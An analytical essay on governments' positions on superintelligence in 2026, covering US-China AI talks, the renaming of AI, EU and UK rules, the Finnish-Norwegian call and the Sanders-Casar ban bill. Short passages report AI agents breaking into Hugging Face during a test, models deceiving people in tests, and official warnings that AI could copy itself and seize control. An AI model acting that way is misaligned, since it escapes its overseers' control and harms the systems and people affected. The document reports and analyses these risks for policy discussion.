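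A confidential channel could exist without the public knowing, and governments have good reasons not to publish its contact details. But a channel meant to prevent misunderstanding is more useful when laboratories and military commanders know which events to report to it.

### Shenzhen in November: people and military decisions

The two accounts differed most after the third summit. The Chinese side reported Xi's call for AI to remain always under human control, and NDTV noted that Washington had not yet published its own version of the talks. Bessent gave the American version a day later in a CNBC interview. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said that under the presidents' agreement people must always be "involved" in "any military decisions" by SI, which should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

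Bessent's sentence contains two standards. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, while "major military actions" would cover something like the start of an offensive. Asked about competition with China, Bessent used the weaker standard, that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds meets it.

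The line Xinhua published, which Rediff prints alongside Bessent's, is about keeping AI in general under human control and does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Bessent may have been describing the same conversation in more specific terms, or Beijing may have preferred not to put a military commitment in writing. Either way, the only source for the agreement is one American official's description of it.

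In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force but is much less well documented.

American conduct around the same time also makes it hard to know what the understanding requires. On 30 September, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). On 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, the United States opposed making the proposed accord on autonomous weapons legally binding. Both decisions are compatible with a human giving the order for major operations, but the administration could have written that principle down in Geneva if it had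 wanted to. Two Senate bills that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in June to preserve human responsibility in warfare have not passed.

Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would operate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He worries that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice. The main difficulty with any promise to keep humans involved is that AI's military advantage comes partly from speed, and careful human checks slow decisions down. An army that performs these checks is therefore slower than one that only pretends to.

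Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race. He told CNBC that they were "two very different" matters, that the United States must stay ahead, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He is right that rivals can agree on a rule of war while they compete, as nuclear powers have done. But his argument for staying ahead includes no point at which the laboratories should stop.

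### The order that renamed AI

Trump announced the new name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", and he ordered all American documents to use what he considered a more accurate word (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He hoped the rest of the world would follow. The executive order came a week later and applied the name to AI as existing law defines it.

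That definition is very broad. Since 2020, federal law has defined AI as, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Spam filters and software that predicts which trucks need new brakes both meet this definition, so federal usage now includes them under "Super Intelligence".

The timing was political. Walker reports that Trump pushed for a new name amid protests over data centres, worries about jobs and warnings from researchers at leading laboratories. His advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Trump also ran polls on his social network, Truth Social, asking followers to choose a name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one.

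In a post quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Trump wrote after the Washington summit that Xi, "like almost everyone else", seemed to like the new name. Beijing was polite but noncommittal. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American choice, and that the parties could talk more and "seek consensus" as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The offer to seek consensus implies that the two presidents had not already agreed on the name. The Chinese list of outcomes used the ordinary term for AI three times in its paragraph on the dialogue, and Xi was still using it in Shenzhen.

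China had practical reasons not to adopt the American term, "super intelligence". WAICO, then two months old, has "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, and Chinese laws, standards and the AI Plus policy use the term too. China would also have had to call for wider access to "super intelligence" for the developing world, which would sound much more alarming than what it proposes. Chinese diplomats avoided offending Trump by respecting his choice of term, and China kept its own.

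### A boast, or an empty word?

On one reading, Trump's renaming turned "superintelligence", the word campaigners used for something they wanted to prohibit, into the name of an American achievement. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", in VOA's rendering. Under the federal definition, the Statement on Superintelligence would call for prohibiting nearly all modern software. A voter who hears every day that America already has superintelligence, and that it recommends films and sorts the post, may not see why anyone would want to ban it.

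On the other reading, renaming all AI "Super Intelligence" means the term no longer distinguishes a chatbot from a machine that outperforms every human expert. Walker points out that superintelligence already had a meaning and that it was unclear whether Trump meant to use the word in that sense. The White House did not immediately answer her question.

The evidence that the word was emptied of its old meaning is stronger. If the administration had adopted the old goal along with the old word, it would presumably have changed what it was trying to build, but the Genesis Mission kept funding the same kinds of science under the new name. Trump was probably looking for a compliment rather than a technical concept, since, judging by his polls, he would have been nearly as happy with "superior intelligence." He also kept saying "AI" after the order. Frudd quotes him telling Fox News after Shenzhen,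 "We're leading in AI by a lot."

Washington does boast, but about leading in AI as it exists today, and it did so before the name changed. The renaming may still make rivals more suspicious. A Chinese official who reads in translation that an American department is spending money to advance "Super Intelligence" needs to know about the order to understand that the money may be for developing a better battery.

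### How to read American documents after September 2026

Before the order, an American president who named superintelligence as a goal and spent money on it would have been making a declared bid. If that test were applied mechanically now, nearly every federal AI grant would count as one. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". That would have been startling from a president in 2024, but two months after the order it restates the 2025 position that the United States is in an AI race and has to win it.

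Spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended either. Reporters choose the spelling when they write down speech, and The Straits Times printed Bessent's term as one word, "superintelligence", while explaining that it was the administration's name for AI. VOA's article uses both meanings within a few paragraphs. It calls AI companies' executives "SI leaders", then quotes a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who clearly meant the old concept when he doubted that people could keep control of a "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than humans in every field.

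A reader can still identify a declared bid by the abilities it describes for the system. An agency's budget request for money to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field would be a declaration, whatever the agency called the system. Company statements are easier to interpret because the order binds federal agencies, not Altman or Wu. Texts from before September 2026 keep their ordinary meaning, so the absence of the word "superintelligence" from the AI Action Plan is still evidence.

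The order also makes a genuine bid easier to overlook, because an official could announce one using the plain word and few people would notice. It could cause trouble for diplomats too. If the two governments ever wanted to negotiate a limit on systems that far exceed human ability, the Americans would first have to find a new name for them.

### "Globalist" rules and human control

Trump opposed international rules on AI at both the UN in New York and APEC in Shenzhen. At the UN he said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He compared warnings that AI might kill everyone to what he regards as hoaxes about climate change and Russia. At APEC two months later he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, and called the technology "almost completely good", though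 with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Kratsios took the same position on the new dialogue, saying it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan.

Xi repeatedly stressed human control. In Washington he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage AI for good and to keep it under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In the Chinese account of those talks, described in Stan's (2026) *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

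These statements are about different kinds of control. Trump objects to international bodies controlling countries and companies, while Xi wants people to control machines. A government could hold both views without contradiction, and to some extent both governments do, since China's sovereignty principle would also make it wary of foreign inspectors. The positions would conflict only if someone concluded that human control requires an outside authority to check the laboratories, which Xi has not proposed in any of these meetings.

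Trump's claims about China's position are harder to reconcile. Before the September talks he wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" exactly where it was, and that China agreed. Afterwards he told reporters that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), which reports his words in Arabic. He may have meant the Chinese or his critics at home. If he meant the Chinese, they made their most important request of the year in private and omitted it from their published accounts. But in the same remarks Trump said both that the talks on the subject were long and that the two sides hadn't spent much time on it, so his account is weak evidence for that conclusion.

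Trump's tone softened between the two summits. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He did not say what the guardrails were. His party had lost ground in the midterm elections between the two statements, which may have made some regulation more attractive to him.

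The rules Trump has signed are voluntary. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. "Super Intelligence" in its title means AI, so the signatories did not promise to build superintelligence or to refrain from building it.

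Xi could use the accord to ask for more. If outside auditors may examine American laboratories, the two governments could at least compare what their auditors and regulators look for. That would be close to the exchange on testing models before release that Bessent described in New York. They would then have to decide what to do when a model fails, and neither government has yet told the other that it would stop a model that failed.

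## Does any state treat the pursuit of superintelligence as illegitimate?

No government appears to treat trying to build superintelligence as wrong no matter who does it. Many governments now warn that AI could escape human control, and more than thirty have asked for stronger international oversight of the most advanced systems, but they expect companies to keep building them. The officeholders who want a ban are mostly legislators in the United States, Britain and Canada. In September 2026, a group of them asked the British government to support a ban, and it declined.

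The evidence is better for some governments than for others. American, Chinese, British and Nordic leaders spoke about AI often in the autumn of 2026, so a call for a ban from any of them would be hard to miss. For India, Brazil, the smaller WAICO members and the Holy See, the finding rests on a few published policies and votes, and for the Security Council's 2026 debate, on reports of a few speeches. A small state could have called for a ban without much notice.

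No government seems to have condemned a named project for aiming at superintelligence. In November 2025, two months after Eddie Wu presented Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused the company of helping the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. The same accusation could be made against a cloud company with no interest in superintelligence.

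### Washington objects to losing

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was probably promising to encourage AI in general, because he renamed AI in the same speech, but taken literally, the statement endorses the pursuit of superintelligence.

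The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 is better evidence. It rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Licensing is the usual legal means of stopping a particular system.

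The Trump administration's export controls are evidence that it objects to a rival's lead, since it would presumably lose interest in restricting China's computing power if China fell hopelessly behind. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The "joint guardrails" he later announced after Shenzhen could show that the administration also objects to missing safeguards, but he has not explained what they are.

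### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about his request twice in the following week, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a different answer each time.

On 14 September Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development". He may have been rejecting the claim that Chinese AI is a threat, rather than dismissing people who fear superintelligence. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* uses "threat narratives" where Xinhua uses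 "fear-mongering", and reports that the question he was answering also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security.

A day later, when a reporter asked how China assesses AI's risks, he was more sympathetic. He said AI was developing at "incredible speed" and countries should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He wanted the UN to lead and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) adds that he had noted the American industry's recent remarks. He did not take a position on slowing down in either answer.

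Beijing had an easy opportunity to support a slower pace of AI development and asked for better safeguards instead. It may have expected Washington to demand the same restraint from Chinese companies, or suspected that the proposal would come with tighter chip controls. But the choice is still informative, because a slowdown by American laboratories would have suited a government interested only in its relative position.

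Chinese officials are almost certainly aware of the more alarming possibilities. Guo said the authorities had just released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks. The first version, from 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. However, the framework is guidance and carries no penalty for companies that ignore its warnings.

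China therefore objects to missing safeguards and, separately, to American dominance. It applies the first objection to itself in words, since Guo spoke of China's own laws and ethical rules. But it attaches no consequence to attempts to build superintelligence, and it has twice let Alibaba announce such an attempt.

### The European Union regulates loss of control

The European Union has gone further than any other major power in writing the danger into law. The preamble to its 2024 AI Act lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act presumes a model has dangerous capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any risks that could spread across the EU, report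 serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. Developers who sign it promise to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

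These rules pass both checks. They bind European developers as well as foreign ones, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or order it to withdraw a model from the market. But the EU objects to missing safeguards. The Act bans certain uses of AI but sets no limit on how capable a system may be, so a company that could show its superintelligence was safe would be free to sell it to Europeans.

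The Act also excludes military and national security uses, and research and development on models not yet on the market. A laboratory that built a superintelligence and kept it in-house could argue that most of the Act did not apply, even though the harm that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would already be possible.

### Britain was asked directly

More than 70 members of the British parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The lawmakers also wanted Burnham to pursue an international agreement against creating superintelligence (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*). Most governments have never had to say whether they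 would ban superintelligence, so Britain's refusal is unusually clear evidence of a government's position.

British ministers acknowledge the danger. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He said the government's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit that November.

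Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country must build machines that leave human beings in charge "as we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. He described superintelligence as a period the country is entering and should prepare for, as David Lammy had at the Security Council a year earlier. A government that sees it that way would not find a ban very useful.

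Still, Burnham's warning gives supporters of a ban a good argument. If control may fall behind capability, keeping his promise of human control "at every level" of development could require someone to stop the work, and he hasn't said who would do it or when. He could answer that in the Manchester compact. Until then, Britain objects to missing safeguards but sets no penalty for them.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, is among the supporters of a ban. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that Britain could lead because it helped to negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. The Biological Weapons Convention also grew out of a British proposal. The precedent is encouraging, but Britain could offer to give up its own weapons in those talks, whereas the leading superintelligence projects are in other countries.

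### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The largest joint statement by governments on the most advanced AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September 2026 on the initiative of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), though news reports often gave the number of countries as 22. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

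The first signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The leaders ask companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify them and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

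The thresholds are the closest a group of governments has come to naming a level of capability that should trigger a response. But the response would be a meeting, and the leaders haven't said what the thresholds are. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and it also promotes nuclear power. A similar body for AI would both inspect AI development and promote it.

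InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb named three worries: biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous weapons. Existing systems already raise all three to some degree. In the text, the leaders warn of serious risks to safety and security "if not appropriately managed", so they object to missing safeguards.

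The signatories do apply the call to themselves, but most of them give up little by doing so because they don't host a leading laboratory. The leader of the United Arab Emirates signed, although the country's state-backed investment firm, MGX, is one of Stargate's first funders. According to The National's *Minimise catastrophes* (2026), the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, asked the United States, Russia and China in October to agree on whether AI should control weapons. He also warned that the public would take a long time to trust AI again if a system left its test environment and hurt people. The Emirates evidently thinks it can fund OpenAI's data centres and still ask for guardrails, which is consistent if its objection is to missing safeguards.

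The call fails the consequence check because it binds nobody. French President Emmanuel Macron said in November that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which also reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Exclusion from the European market would hurt any large AI company, but it would be a penalty for breaking security principles, not for seeking superintelligence.

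### At the United Nations

Three leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2017, and 135 did so in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned during the 2026 week that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

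Speakers at the Security Council's 2025 debate expressed plenty of alarm about AI, but no government proposed renouncing superintelligence. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, compared governing AI to the Council's earlier work on nuclear weapons. Pakistan has long wanted a ban on weapons that work without meaningful human control, which would prohibit one use of AI without restricting its development.

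In September 2026 the Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. The American and Chinese representatives continued to argue over global governance.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has gone a little further than most governments. In his farewell speech to the General Assembly, he asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But he said the aim was not to stop innovation, and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

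### India, Brazil and other WAICO members

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles, "innovation over restraint", is that officials should generally prefer responsible innovation to caution. The guidelines list loss of control among AI's risks, but India has decided for now to rely mostly on existing law and voluntary measures so as not to slow the industry much.

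A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would ban some AI systems, including autonomous weapons and social scoring by the state. Like the EU's bans, these apply to particular uses, and a general-purpose system would remain legal however capable it was. At the UN, Brazil voted for the Russian draft on monopolies and wider access, which suggests it worries at least as much about missing out on advanced AI as about its dangers.

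The other WAICO members have said still less about superintelligence. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Finnish and Norwegian call, so a government can join a Chinese-led organisation and still ask for outside checks on frontier models. Most members want more AI than they have and have little reason to condemn companies for pursuing a goal they may regard as remote.

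### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has more reason than most states to object to the pursuit of superintelligence itself. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, mentions AGI and superintelligence by name. It notes that some people fear they could "eclipse the human person" while others welcome them, and it doesn't take sides in that passage. It later warns against treating AI as a substitute for God, which it calls idolatry.

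The Church's objection to idolatry is about how people regard a machine, so it would apply to someone who worshipped a chatbot but might not apply to an engineer who built a superintelligence to cure diseases. The Church is more definite about weapons. Pope Francis told the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Church could condemn the building of superintelligence just as specifically. It has no laboratories to restrain and no sanctions to impose, so a condemnation would have only moral force, though moral force played some part in the history of the nuclear taboo.

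### Legislators who want a ban

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

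The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the bill would have banned AGI, and a prosecutor could have argued that it covered existing chatbots. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires that the system exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. This is closer to the usual meaning, but the system need not exceed people by much.

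The bill would do several things:

- Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligence.
- A ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would cover abilities such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, or modifying the system's own functions.
- Developers would have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and could not deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.
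- The department would then review companies' plans before development and approve advanced systems before release. It could order a dangerous system off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty".
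- American policy would be to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

The pause would apply at the same number of operations as the EU's presumption of dangerous capabilities. In Europe, developers who cross that threshold must test and report, while the American bill would temporarily stop their work altogether. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computing to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would cover every leading developer. It would last until the department was running, which would give a president who wanted development to resume a reason to staff the department.

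The ban on precursors is the bill's most sensible and riskiest part. Casar said it targets recursive self-improvement, which would stop companies long before anyone had to decide whether a system counted as superintelligent. But the ban also covers deception, and researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests. A strict regulator could use that provision to ban a large part of today's industry, although Casar has said he doesn't want to pause all AI systems.

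Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to an American pause without an international agreement. The bill's sponsors answer that the United States would seek such an agreement. This only partly answers the objection, since the pause would start at once while a treaty might take years. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies supported the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

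As written, the bill passes both checks. It would bind American companies first, with prison terms for violators, and it would use export controls against any country, friendly or not, that pursued superintelligence. If Congress enacted it, the United States would treat that pursuit as illegitimate.

Both versions were still in committee in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, asked the party to make the ban a priority on its first day in control. But the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and repeated his demand.

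Sobel's bill is the nearest counterpart abroad. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats the American and British bills as parts of the same movement. In Canada, the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded members of several parties to endorse a statement asking the government to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence, on the principle "trust but verify". The supporters include four Conservative MPs, seven senators and the Bloc Québécois, whose spokesman signed on behalf of all its MPs. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which asks for tests and standards, so his government's position is quite different from that of the statement's supporters.

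### Governments by kind of objection

| Government | Main objection | Does it apply the objection to itself? | What consequence does it attach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government found | The goal itself | | |
| United States (executive) | A rival's lead | No | Export controls on other countries |
| China | Missing safeguards; American dominance | In words; its binding rules cover public services and exempt research | None for building superintelligence |
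| European Union | Missing safeguards | Yes, except for defence and early research | Fines and withdrawal of models |
| United Kingdom | Missing safeguards | In words | None yet; a G20 compact is planned for 2027 |
| Finland, Norway and other signatories | Missing safeguards | Yes, though few host a leading laboratory | None in the call |
| France | Missing safeguards | Yes | Loss of market access, as a proposal |
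| United Arab Emirates | Missing safeguards, especially in weapons | In words, while funding Stargate | None |
| India | Missing safeguards | Yes, lightly | Mostly voluntary measures |
| Brazil | Missing safeguards; unequal access | Yes, in a bill | Bans on certain uses, if the bill becomes law |
| Most other WAICO members | Unequal access | Not applicable | None |
| Holy See | Missing safeguards, with moral doubts about the goal | It has no laboratories | None |

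The EU and the American executive come closest to passing the checks, but neither objects to the goal of building superintelligence, and the people who do object don't control a government.

### Do governments accept superintelligence, or not believe in it?

One explanation for this result is that governments have considered superintelligence and accept it as a goal, provided that someone keeps it under control. Another is that they don't expect it soon, or at all, and so have never judged it. In that case, they might condemn the goal later without having to change their minds.

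Disbelief in superintelligence explains the 2025 documents well. The American and Chinese plans don't use the word, and the State Council's AI Plus targets are based on technology at roughly today's level. Disbelief also fits much of what governments did in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked for pre-release tests and incident reports, which are sensible responses to AI agents that break into computers. Stubb's list of worries did not include a machine more capable than humanity.

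Britain is harder to explain this way. Burnham told parliament that AI might soon build better AI without people, and his government had already refused a ban. This looks like conditional acceptance. But Narayan may have been using "superintelligence" as loosely as Trump did. His examples of what the age of superintelligence would bring were new medicines, more time for care workers and more productive businesses, which people already expect from ordinary AI.

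The EU's position is similar. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, though officials had once expected this around 2050. Some scientists criticised the claim, but the Commission continued with a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories" to train very large models. If von der Leyen believed her forecast, the expectation of rapid progress made the Commission keener to build.

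Governments might also disapprove of the goal but keep quiet because they don't want to stop alone or demand something that Washington and Beijing would refuse. This would not explain why states without laboratories are silent, since they could ask everyone to stop and lose almost nothing. But Stubb hoped to bring in both the United States and China, and he left the form of the proposed institution open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN. He may have left out a pause for similar tactical reasons.

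On the whole, disbelief or inattention better explains the position of most governments, and conditional acceptance better explains that of Britain and probably the EU. The evidence would be stronger if more governments had to answer a direct question, as Burnham's did. OpenAI's leaders raised one on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to Phillips. A government that replied to them would have to say how capable a machine it is willing to let anyone build, including its own companies.
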